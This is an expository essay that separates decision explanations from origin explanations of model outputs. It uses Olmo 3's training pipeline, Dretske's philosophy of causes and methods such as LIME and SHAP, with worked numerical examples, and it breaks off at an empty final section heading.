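# Explaining a model's behaviour and explaining the causal chain from training data to output

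## The steps between collected data and a model's output

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that no programmer wrote by hand. A training procedure sets the weights by running the program on many examples and adjusting them slightly each time to improve the results. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and together with the input they determine the output. A language model, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses billions of weights to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of a text. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

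Someone who asks why a chatbot gave an odd answer may want to know what in the prompt and the current model led to it, or how the model came to be one that answers this way. Both questions concern a single causal chain, which begins with collecting text and ends with words on a screen.

Outsiders can rarely follow the whole chain. *Open-weight* releases contain the finished weights but not the exact training data. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model cheaply, contrasts them with *open-recipe* releases, which also include the code, the settings, and either the data or a way to rebuild it. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion weights, is an open-recipe model. Far stronger models exist, but few have so full a public record. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests and ranks AI models, placed the Olmo family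 first in its openness index. Ai2 published what its *Olmo 3* announcement calls the "model flow", which includes every stage, dataset, dependency and checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training). The technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), gives figures for nearly every step.

### From the web to a training set

**Collection.** The Olmo team began with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, dating from mid-2013 to the end of 2024. These contained 252.6 billion documents. The team's own crawler added 238 million PDFs, mainly from academic sites. It followed the files in which site owners state what crawlers may take, and it did not bypass paywalls. The rest of the data was program code, mathematical web pages, research papers and Wikipedia. The developer chooses the sources and the cutoff date, but site owners also have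 some control over what is collected, and the amount varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model whose developers also apply an owner's opt-out to copies crawled before the owner objected.

**Filtering.** Next, simple rules removed most of the web pages, including those from blocklisted addresses, those full of symbols or repetition, and those that a language detector did not score as English. The length limits alone removed about 40% of the documents. Roughly 39 billion remained. People set the thresholds, largely by copying an earlier open dataset called DCLM, and machines applied them to more pages than the team could have read. Computing for this step cost about $11,300.

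**Removing duplicates.** Deleting exact copies cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents, and deleting near-copies cut it to 9.8 billion. A last pass removed long passages that recur across pages, such as standard footers, and left 9.7 billion. Chance had a small effect on what remained, because the software kept an arbitrary one of each set of exact copies. It also looked for near-copies separately in 32 parts of the collection, so two near-copies in different parts could both survive.

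**Labelling.** In older machine learning, people labelled each example with the right answer. With billions of documents, models do most of the labelling. A small classifier, trained on labels from larger language models, sorted the Olmo web pages into 24 topics. It agreed with the reference label on about 76% of a test sample of 20,000 documents. A second classifier scored each page for quality, which in this recipe means resemblance to a set of good examples. These were mostly chatbot conversations and instruction data, along with answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The bad examples were ordinary web pages. For the PDF privacy filter, human annotators helped identify the kinds of document that weren't meant to be public. Language models then applied this scheme and removed 4.9% of the PDFs.

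The labels determine how often each kind of text appears in training. To choose the proportions, the team trained many tiny models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicts test results from the mixture. They then dropped low-scoring pages within each web topic and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The resulting dataset, Dolma 3 Mix, has 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from PDFs, 7% from code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks.

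**Tokens** are the pieces of text that a language model processes, such as whole words, parts of words and punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Olmo 3 kept the tokenizer of its predecessor, OLMo 2, which is described in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). That tokenizer derives from one that OpenAI published. People who never worked on a model can therefore shape it through the tokenizer it inherits.

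Call everything that comes out of these steps, together with the material for the later training stages, the dataset **D**.

### From random numbers to finished weights

Before a model has learned anything, software fills its weights with small random numbers. Computers generate these numbers from a starting value called the random seed, and the same seed always yields the same sequence. The seed, written **r**, fixes the starting weights and the order of the data during training.

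**Pretraining** is the first, long stage of learning from bulk text. The software feeds in sequences of 8,192 tokens, and at each position the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that comes next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the average penalty over a batch, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3, a batch held about 8.4 million tokens, and training took about 650,000 updates over about 44 days. The team planned one pass through the data but stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, so this model never saw about 7% of the mixture during pretraining. The order of presentation determined which documents it missed.

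The next stage, midtraining, was shorter and used 100 billion tokens with more mathematics, code and question-answering. Other language models had written much of this text. For the larger model, the team ran midtraining twice, with different seeds for the data order, and averaged the two sets of weights. On one test of school mathematics, the averaged model scored 5 points higher than the first run and 2 points higher than the second, so two runs with the same data and settings differed by about 3 points. The team then trained on another 100 billion tokens, including many long documents, which increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

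At this point the model continues text, but it is not yet much of an assistant. The later stages of training, called post-training, shape how it behaves with users.

**Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on example responses that the model learns to imitate. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, had about 2.25 million examples. Many of the prompts came from real conversations between people and chatbots, and the responses came mostly from two models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The team removed examples that mention other developers and included 290 about Olmo's own identity. They tried four learning rates, which control the size of each weight adjustment, and chose among the resulting models using benchmarks and informal questions that they call a "vibe test".

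**Preference training** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In many recipes, a person or a model compares the two. Olmo 3 Think's 200,000 pairs involved no such comparison, because a model with 32 billion weights wrote every "better" response and one with 0.6 billion wrote every "worse" one. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the 7-billion-weight model simply to imitate the better responses, its average test score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer the same kind of response over the weak one raised the score to 72.9. The effect of a text on a model evidently depends on how the training procedure uses it.

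**Reinforcement learning** uses prompts without responses to copy. The model writes several responses to each prompt, each response gets a score, called the reward, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more probable. Olmo 3 Think trained on about 105,000 such prompts. For mathematics, a program compared the answer with a reference and returned 1 or 0. Other programs ran test cases on code or checked that a response followed its instructions. For general chat, another language model gave a score between 0 and 1. Chance affects this stage more than the earlier ones because the model trains on its own randomly sampled responses. Sampling also continues while the weights change, so machine timing affects which version of the model writes which words.

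The first release came after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 later resumed the run for 21 more days to make Olmo 3.1 Think. Ai2 stopped at 2,300 steps because it lacked the computing power to continue, although scores were still rising.

The order of the stages varies between developers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives the same order as Olmo 3, but Xu and colleagues put reinforcement learning before preference training. Developers also use different names for the stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, has to allow for this when assessing whether a company has described every stage.

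All of this fits into one line. Write **A** for the training procedure: the model's design, the penalty, the learning rates, the order of the stages, the reward rules, the averaging, the decision to stop. Write **θ** (theta) for the finished weights. Then

**θ = A(D, r)**

A change in D, A or r normally changes θ. The two midtraining runs of Olmo 3 shared D and A but differed in r. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a quite different kind of language model, trained on Dolma 3 Mix, which amounts to keeping the pretraining part of D and replacing A. The line simplifies practice in two ways. A includes human judgements, such as the vibe test, that no script fully records. And r has to cover every chance variation in the run, including machine timing, so the seed alone may not be enough to reproduce θ exactly.

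### From a prompt to an answer

Once people use the model, θ stays fixed and the input varies. The company that runs a chatbot usually supplies part of the input, a *system prompt* placed before the conversation that sets out the assistant's role and rules. Users often never see this text, though the Apertus developers print theirs in an appendix to their report. The software joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and the user's new message into one sequence of tokens.

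The model uses that sequence to compute a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random, a step called *sampling*. Whoever runs the model controls how random the draw is through a setting called temperature, *T*. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. Ettinger and colleagues tested Olmo 3 Think at a temperature of 0.6, where a token three times as likely as another becomes about six times as likely. They also kept only the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the total probability. Each token drawn joins the input for the next, so one early draw can change the rest of a long answer. When the team ran 14 models through their tests three times each, a model's score on a set of hard science questions typically varied by about 1.5 points between runs, with the same weights and the same questions.

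Write **x** for everything supplied at the moment of use: system prompt, conversation, sampling settings, and the seed for the draws. Write **f** for the computation and **y** for the output. Then

**y = f(x; θ)**

A simple classifier, such as an email spam filter, has a shorter chain with the same structure. D is a set of old messages, each labelled by a user who either pressed "report spam" or left the message alone. A might be a textbook method that gives each word a weight, positive if the word suggests spam and negative if it does not. In the simplest such methods r hardly matters, because every starting point leads to practically the same weights. The new message is x, and y is "spam" or "not spam". The filter has no system prompt, post-training or sampling, but both equations still apply unchanged.

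### Two questions about one output

Putting the second equation together with the first gives y = f(x; A(D, r)), and the two readings of "why" divide it between them.

A **decision explanation** is an account of why a finished model f, with its weights θ taken as given, produced output y for input x. It identifies which properties of x, and of the computation f carries out on x, produced y. An investigator can test it by changing the input or an intermediate step of the computation while keeping the weights fixed.

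An **origin explanation** explains why data collection, cleaning and training produced a model that behaves this way. It accounts for θ in terms of D, A, r and the decisions that determined what D contains. The corresponding test is to change the data to some D′, retrain to get θ′ = A(D′, r), and check whether f(x; θ′) still equals y.

In *Position*, an essay on what a science of AI should study, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in almost the same words, separating "why did a model do X on Y input" from "why did the model develop this behavior?" Philosophers draw a related distinction between triggering and structuring causes.

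Suppose the spam filter sends a landlord's message about the rent to the junk folder. A decision explanation might be that the message contained "urgent" and "bank transfer", and the weights on those words pushed the total over the threshold. An origin explanation, which can be true at the same time, might be that training put a high weight on "bank transfer" because users had reported a wave of fake invoices in the months before, while almost nobody marks a genuine payment request as genuine.

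Both kinds of explanation apply to a language model. If someone asks Olmo 3 who built it and it names Ai2, a decision explanation would trace how the fixed weights processed the question and made that name probable. An origin explanation might begin with the 290 identity examples and the filter that removed other developers' names, though only a comparison with a model trained without it would show how much either contributed.

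Much of the literature on explaining models uses the term *post-hoc*, Latin for "after this". A **post-hoc method** explains a model after training, without changing how it was trained. The alternative is to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. A post-hoc method can answer either of the two questions. Most hold θ fixed and give decision explanations, which suits researchers who have only a model's final weights, as Ai2 observed in November 2026 is often the case. If D is on record, researchers can also investigate origins after training. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, from August 2026, describes researchers who traced Olmo's ability to reason about social situations back to the training text, where dialogue-rich writing about people had an outsized influence.

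## What triggers an output and what shaped the model

The terms *triggering cause* and *structuring cause* come from the philosopher Fred Dretske. In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he argues that a person's reasons help explain an action even if nerve cells and muscles account for every movement in it. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates the distinction with a thermostat. When the temperature in a house falls below 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the heater comes on. The fall in temperature is the triggering cause, the event that sets the process off now. It does not explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. The structuring cause explains that, and here it is the work of the person who connected the wires. Looking for a structuring cause means asking "what caused C to cause M rather than something else", where C is an event inside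 the system and M is the resulting behaviour (Dretske, quoted in Potter and Mitchell, 2025, *Beyond Mechanism*).

Dretske (2004) gives the example of a computer mouse in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while hardware and programming structure it. Connecting the thermostat's wires was a past event, but hardware and programming are conditions that still hold while the cursor moves, and this difference matters for machine learning. In a language model, the input x is the trigger. The weights θ and the program that uses them correspond to the hardware and programming, and the training that produced θ corresponds to connecting the wires. Citing the weights without explaining their origin belongs to a decision explanation. Only an account of what produced them is an origin explanation.

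Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, imagine a friend's house where the garage door opens as the day gets warmer. A visitor could trace every step, from the metal strip that bends in the thermostat to the current that reaches the motor, and still wonder why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. The wiring could be exactly the same whether it was installed to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or as a joke.

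Dretske's closest example to model training is a rat that learns to press a lever. At first, a light in the cage produces an internal state in the rat that has no connection with pressing. Eventually the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Because pressing brings food only when the light is on, the internal state gradually comes to cause pressing. From then on, the light triggers a press, and the structuring cause is the training, in which food depended on the light. Reinforcement learning of a language model is similar, since the model produces varied responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Nobody chooses the individual connections in the rat's brain or the individual weights in the model.

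Dretske also held that the rat's internal state comes to cause pressing *because of what it indicates*, and that the content of a belief can therefore explain behaviour. Much of the criticism is aimed at that step. Hofmann and Schulte (2014), in *The structuring causes of behavior*, argue that the real structuring causes are facts about which things occurred together, not facts about meaning. If they are right, an origin explanation of a model is unaffected, because training responds to patterns of co-occurrence in the data, and a researcher can cite those patterns without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

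Other criticisms do limit what an origin explanation can deliver. Figdor (2003), in *Can mental representations be triggering causes?*, reports a common complaint that Dretske explained why a *type* of state causes a type of movement, when his critics wanted an account of each single case. Similarly, Olmo 3's identity examples may help explain why the model tends to name Ai2 as its maker, but explaining why it did so in one particular conversation also requires the question, the rest of the prompt and the random draws.

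Ludwig objects that behaviour is too plastic for Dretske's account. Someone who believes you have insulted them may do nothing, insult you back or hit you, depending on what else they believe and want. Similarly, what a model learned from one set of training examples combines with everything else in its weights, so its effect can vary from prompt to prompt. Ludwig also points out that a structuring cause is always relative to a type of effect and a background condition. The claim that the identity examples caused the answer is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which behaviour it covers and what the rest of the training was.

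### How far the comparison with biology goes

Biologists have made a similar distinction for longer. Mayr (1961), an evolutionary biologist, asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire began to fly south on the night of 25 August. A cold air mass had passed over that day, and the shortening days had already made the bird ready to leave. Mayr called these the *proximate* causes. The *ultimate* causes were that an insect-eater would starve there in winter, and that evolution had given warblers a genetic constitution that responds to such signals. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler had no such constitution and stayed. Mayr thought that a complete understanding needed both kinds of cause, and that biologists had had many heated arguments because one side meant proximate causes and the other meant ultimate ones.

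In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, expanded this into four questions. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, arranges them in a table, which in slightly simplified form looks like this:

| | As a sequence over time | As a single form |
|---|---|---|
| **Proximate** | Development: how does the trait develop in an individual? | Mechanism: what is the structure of the trait? |
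| **Evolutionary** | Evolutionary history: how did the trait arise in the species? | Adaptive significance: how have variations in the trait influenced fitness? |

Mayr's distinction separates the rows of Nesse's table, but Dretske's cuts across them. The rat's training is part of its individual development, which makes it proximate in the table, yet it is Dretske's model case of a structuring cause. The split between decision and origin explanations follows Dretske's distinction, with mechanism in the first group and both development and evolutionary history in the second. "Proximate" and "ultimate" would therefore be misleading names for the two kinds of explanation.

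*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019) proposed that scientists study AI systems much as they study animals, and adapted Tinbergen's questions to organise the work. In the summary on the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 1* page, machines have mechanisms that produce behaviour, and their development brings information from the environment into that behaviour. The consequences of their behaviour make some machines more common and others less so. Machines also have an evolutionary history, because earlier designs and human decisions still affect them. For Olmo 3, the mechanism is the computation that turns a prompt into probabilities, the development is its training, and the evolutionary history includes its inherited tokenizer. An origin explanation may have to draw on both the training and the inheritance.

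He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also recommend Tinbergen's questions to AI researchers. They observe that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network, mainly analyses networks after training. In Tinbergen's terms, that research is mostly about mechanism.

Training resembles evolution only loosely. Naomi Saphra uses the comparison in *Interpretability Creationism*, an essay in The Gradient, to argue that interpretability researchers should pay more attention to training, but she grants that adjusting weights step by step is not literally evolution. Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce at different rates, while a training program calculates how to adjust a single set of weights. Training several candidates and keeping one, as the Olmo team did with its four learning rates, is closer to natural selection.

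Evolution and model training also differ in purpose. Mayr separated the historical question "how come?" from "what for?", and natural selection has no designer who could answer the second. Model developers do have aims, but the penalties and rewards they write may capture those aims badly. "What for?" can therefore have one answer about what the developer intended and another about what training encouraged.

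Developers can sometimes test an explanation of what shaped a model by rerunning training on different data, whereas biologists can't rerun the history of warblers without winters.

### Two interventions that can disagree

Saphra adds in the same essay that causal claims require interventions, which means changing a supposed cause and seeing what happens. Testing a decision explanation means changing the input and comparing f(x; θ) with f(x′; θ), while testing an origin explanation means changing the training data and comparing f(x; A(D, r)) with f(x; A(D′, r)).

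An investigator can also test an origin explanation by keeping D and changing part of the training procedure A, such as a reward rule. As with Olmo 3's two midtraining runs, a single model retrained on D′ may differ from the original by chance, so a sound comparison needs several seeds on each dataset.

The prompt x is also much easier to vary than the training data D. Rahwan and colleagues noted that outsiders can often observe only the inputs and outputs of commercial systems. This lets them vary x but not D. Trying another prompt takes seconds, whereas pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model took weeks, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the effect of removing data without retraining.

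A model with a single weight is enough to show that the interventions can come apart. Let the model be y = θx, and let training choose the θ that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible, a method called least squares. The formula is

**θ = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ²**

The datasets A = {(1, 2), (2, 4)} and B = {(1, 0), (2, 5)} give the same θ. (A here is a dataset, not the training procedure.) For dataset A, θ = (1·2 + 2·4) / (1 + 4) = 10/5 = 2. For dataset B, θ = (1·0 + 2·5) / (1 + 4) = 10/5 = 2. Both models therefore predict 6 at x = 3.

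Now remove the first point from each and fit again. Dataset A keeps (2, 4), which gives θ = 8/4 = 2 and the same prediction, 6. Dataset B keeps (2, 5), which gives θ = 10/4 = 2.5 and a prediction of 7.5. Removing the second point instead produces an even larger gap:

| Dataset | θ from both points | Prediction at x = 3 | Without the first point | Without the second point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
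| B | 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 0 |

Every experiment on the input gives the same result for the two models, because both double x. Changing x from 3 to 4 changes both predictions from 6 to 8. The models therefore share all their decision explanations. But without the first data point, B's prediction would have been different, while A's would not. Since the weight and the input are identical in the two cases, no method that uses only θ and x can correctly determine for both models whether the prediction depended on that data point.

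θ does not show how far each point lay from the fitted line. Both points of A lie exactly on the line, while B's first point is 2 below it and B's second is 1 above. Only someone with the data can find that out, even though the model is not opaque and anyone can read its one weight and do the multiplication.

### Whether the weights make the history irrelevant

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic and still deny that training history has any place in explaining an output. The argument goes like this:

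1. The output is y = f(x; θ), so for a given x and θ it does not depend on D in any further way.
2. D affects y only through θ.
3. If a fact makes no further difference to y once certain other facts are in hand, it adds nothing to the explanation of y.
4. Therefore, for anyone who has x and θ, the training history adds nothing to the explanation of y.

The first two premises are true. In the regression, for example, a weight of 2 and an input of 3 give 6 regardless of which dataset the weight came from.

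Premise 3 is the weak one, because it would also rule out the prompt. A language model computes its output in layers, and each layer works on numbers that the previous one produced. Once the numbers in the final layer are fixed, the output no longer depends on the prompt. The same is true of any cause in a chain once a later link is fixed. Premise 3 therefore implies that the prompt adds nothing to the explanation of the output, which nobody believes.

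A narrower version of premise 3 is right. If the question is "why y, given θ?", facts about D add nothing to the answer, because the question already takes their whole effect as given. The sceptic has shown that a decision explanation can leave out history, but the argument does not address the separate question "why θ?". Trott, in *How a model got its weights*, takes much the same view of research on final checkpoints. Researchers can learn from it what behaviour one configuration of weights produces, but little or nothing about how the model arrived at that configuration.

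Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. Optogenetics lets them use light to switch chosen nerve cells on or off and so make an animal perform or stop a behaviour. Potter and Mitchell argue that this control shows which activity triggers the behaviour in a brain already organised to respond that way, but not how the brain came to be organised that way. They therefore reject the natural thought that such control leaves little else to understand.

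One of Ludwig's objections to Dretske partly supports the sceptic. Ludwig argues that we could explain the actions of a person who has existed for only five minutes by citing their reasons, although they have no learning history. Similarly, if an engineer had typed the weights of Olmo 3 into a computer by hand five minutes ago, the result would behave exactly as the trained model does, and every decision explanation would still apply. The origin explanation would be entirely different, since it would have to be about the engineer.

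So some things about a model make sense without its history. The regression model works by doubling its input, and nobody needs the data to understand that. Saphra comes close to denying this in an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), where she says that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". She makes a stronger, more specific point that some structures in language models that look important may be vestigial, left over from earlier in training and no longer in use. A researcher could discover that such a structure is unused by disabling it in the finished model, but would have to look at training to learn why it is there.

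### Cases near the line

In some uses of language models, it is less obvious what counts as trigger and what counts as structure. Suppose a cooking website's chatbot has a system prompt that restricts it to food, and it declines a user's question about tax. If the model answers when the restriction is removed and θ is unchanged, the restriction is part of x and belongs in the decision explanation.

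Yet the website's staff wrote the system prompt in advance, and it determines how the model responds to a whole class of later questions, as wiring determines how a thermostat responds to cold. Ludwig's point about background conditions resolves this, because writing the prompt was a structuring cause relative to the user's question, while the prompt is part of the trigger relative to the weights. Someone who asks why "the chatbot" declined has to say whether they mean the model or the whole product. The developer could also have trained the refusal into the weights with fine-tuning examples, in which case editing the system prompt might make no difference.

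Prompts can also contain worked examples, such as three English words with their French translations, followed by a fourth English word. Models often continue the pattern, which researchers call in-context learning, although no weights change. If the translations are in Spanish instead, a capable model will usually switch to Spanish with the same θ, so the examples are triggers. The same word pairs may well occur in the training data D too, but deleting them from the prompt and deleting them from D are separate experiments that can have quite different results.

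Training helps explain why the model continues patterns at all, and Mayr describes a comparable contrast in birds. A young cowbird grows up in another species' nest, yet it seeks out other cowbirds without ever having seen one. A gosling follows the first moving object it can, so it inherits only the capacity to become attached to something. A model that picks up a task from its prompt is more like the gosling, except that the effect ends when the examples leave the prompt.

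If a model keeps learning while people use it, θ has no final value, so an explanation has to specify which date's θ it uses. For example, a spam filter might adjust its weights whenever someone presses "report spam". A message that arrives on Monday triggers the filter's verdict on it and, if the user reports it, also helps structure Tuesday's verdicts. The definitions still work as long as the weights stay fixed while the model produces one output. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, the weights sometimes changed partway through a response, so different versions of the model could write parts of it. A decision explanation of such a response has to explain each token separately. In many chatbots that appear to learn about their users, the software stores notes and inserts them into later prompts, which changes x but not θ.

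A decision explanation is least satisfying when the model recites a text word for word. Suppose a user types the first line of a famous poem and the model supplies the other thirty. The decision explanation is that the first line, together with the weights, made each following word very probable. This is true, and it passes its test if a different first line leads to a different text. But the prompt doesn't account for the wording of the other thirty lines, which came from D by way of θ. The origin explanation is needed to explain why the output consists of these words.

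An investigator who tests that explanation by deleting one copy of a famous poem and retraining may see no change, because the poem appears on many web pages. Likewise, if we remove either point from Dataset A, the other still gives θ = 2, but removing both leaves nothing to fit. To show that the poem's presence in the data explains the recitation, the investigator has to remove every copy, including near-copies that the duplicate filter missed.

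## What feature-attribution methods explain

Feature attribution is a group of post-hoc methods that explain a single output by giving each feature of the input a number for its share of the responsibility. The features might be the words of an email, the pixels of a photograph, or the income and age on a loan form. The methods need the trained model and the input, and sometimes other inputs for comparison. Those in common use don't require the labels of the training examples or information about how training set the weights.

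### Fitting a simple model around one input

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a complicated model by fitting a simple one to its behaviour near a single input. For a text classifier, the steps are:

1. Make thousands of copies of the text, each with a random selection of its words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record the outputs.
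3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original text.
4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, using only a handful of words, so that the weighted squared errors are as small as possible.
5. Report the coefficients of the linear model as the importance of those words.

For photographs, the software greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen posts right, but LIME's decision explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. To find out why it relied on those words, the researchers had to go beyond LIME and look at the training data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The researchers also went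 beyond LIME to train a second classifier on a cleaned version of the data, without many of the words that would not carry over to other texts. On a fresh collection of websites, it scored 69.0%, compared with 57.3% for the original.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The researchers could also explain why the classifier used snow, but only because they had chosen the photographs.

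### Sharing out credit with Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley described a fair way to divide a group's winnings among players who contribute unequally. The players join one at a time, each gets what their arrival adds, and the results are averages over every possible order of arrival. SHAP treats the features as players and the model's output as the winnings. The credit for feature *i* is

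**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]**

Here F is the set of all features, and the sum is over every set S of features that excludes *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S arrive before *i*. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest have values from a *background sample* of other inputs. When S is empty, v(S) is the baseline.

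Lundberg and Lee proved that, once the value function v is chosen, the Shapley formula is the only one with all three of these properties: the credits add up to the model's output minus the baseline, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

Take the model f = 2a − 3b. In the background sample a and b both average 1, and the input to explain has a = 4 and b = 2. Because the model is linear, its average output equals its output for the average input:

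| Known features | Value of a | Value of b | Output, 2a − 3b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a only | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| b only | 1 | 2 | −4 |
| Both | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If a is added first, the output goes from −1 to 5, a gain of 6. If a is added second, the output goes from −4 to 2, again a gain of 6. By the same reasoning, b contributes −3 in either order. The credits are 6 and −3, and −1 + 6 − 3 gives the output, 2. For any linear model, a feature's credit is its coefficient times its value minus its average, which here gives 2 × (4 − 1) = 6 for a and −3 × (2 − 1) = −3 for b.

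Data enter this calculation only through the background averages. If those averages were 2 for a and 3 for b, the baseline would be −5, and the credits would be 2 × (4 − 2) = 4 for a and −3 × (2 − 3) = 3 for b. The credit for b would change sign even though the model and the input stayed the same. The coefficients 2 and −3 presumably came from training, but the formula would return the same credits if someone had made them up.

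SHAP's background sample often comes from the training set, but SHAP uses only the sample's inputs, not its labels. Dataset A and Dataset B from the previous section both produce the model y = 2x and differ only in their labels. With either as the background, the baseline is 3 and the input x = 3 gets a credit of 3, so we can't tell from the credit which dataset the model was trained on.

Shapley regression values, an older method that Lundberg and Lee describe as a forerunner of SHAP, come closer to the training process because they compare models trained with and without a feature. They require a new model for every subset of features, which means more than a million models for 20 features. Later methods made the calculation practical by averaging over sampled values instead of retraining. As a result, SHAP estimates what the finished model predicts when a feature is unknown, not what a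 model trained without that feature would have predicted.

### Gradients

Software can directly calculate a neural network's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each input number changes. For f = 2a − 3b, the gradient is (2, −3) for every input. For an image, the result is usually a *saliency map*, a picture in which the pixels that matter most are brightest.

A gradient can mislead when the output has levelled off. If a model already assigns a probability near 1 to a photograph showing a dog, small changes anywhere in the image, even in the dog's face, may barely affect the output. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often a black image, to the actual one. It then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature. *Layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP, instead passes the output backwards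 through the network, dividing each unit's share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed.

Even for the two-feature model, the choice of method and baseline matters:

| Method | Credit for a | Credit for b |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient times input | 8 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 8 | −6 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1) | 6 | −3 |
| SHAP, background average (1, 1) | 6 | −3 |
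| SHAP, background average (2, 3) | 4 | 3 |

The gradient is largest in magnitude for b, while the values in every other row are largest in magnitude for a. The rows are all correct, but they measure different things about the same model.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different outcome, rather than dividing credit among the input's features. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. To find such a change, software searches for the input closest to the real one that gives the desired result.

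Suppose a bank uses 2a − 3b as a credit score and lends to anyone who scores at least 5. An applicant with a = 4 and b = 2 scores 2. Raising a to 5.5 would be enough, and so would lowering b to 1. If a is income and b is the number of missed payments last year, the applicant can now change only a. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals rather than just the nearest. Each counterfactual changes the model's input and leaves the model itself fixed.

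### True to the model or true to the data

The Shapley formula does not specify how to calculate v(S), and researchers have argued about what values to use for the features outside S. The *interventional* approach draws these values from the background sample without considering the input's values for the features in S. The *observational* approach draws them from inputs with similar values for the features in S.

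The worked case used the interventional approach. Now suppose that each extra unit of a or b goes with an extra half unit of the other on average. Given that a is 4, the expected value of b is 2.5 rather than 1, so v for a alone drops from 5 to 0.5. Given that b is 2, the expected value of a is 1.5, so v for b alone rises from −4 to −3. The credits for a and b become 3.25 and −0.25 instead of 6 and −3.

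Critics of the observational approach object that it can credit features the model never uses. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example. They used health survey records of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional approach gave body mass index no credit, while the observational approach gave it some because it is correlated with features the model does use. Critics of the interventional approach object that it runs the model on combinations of values that no real person has.

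Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and observational approaches depends on the purpose. For loan applicants they favour the interventional approach, because it is "true to the model". They trained a model to predict defaults on a lending site, then set each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one.

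For biology, "True to the Model or True to the Data?" favours being "true to the data". Its experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to pick out a few genes from each correlated group, and the observational approach, which spreads credit across such groups, recovered more of the 40. Retraining the model with a penalty that spreads weight across correlated genes, and then using the interventional approach, gave much the same result. So a change in the training procedure can alter the credits as much as a change in the attribution method.

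The observational approach is "true to the data" in the sense that it reflects correlations among the input features. It does not trace an output back to training examples. For example, it gave credit to body mass index even though the model was trained without that column and cannot have learned anything from it. Neither approach uses the labels or the training procedure, so neither gives an origin explanation. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another option, which fills in the absent features using causal relations among the features, such as the effect of age on blood pressure, but these are also relations between inputs.

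### Tests with random weights and shuffled labels

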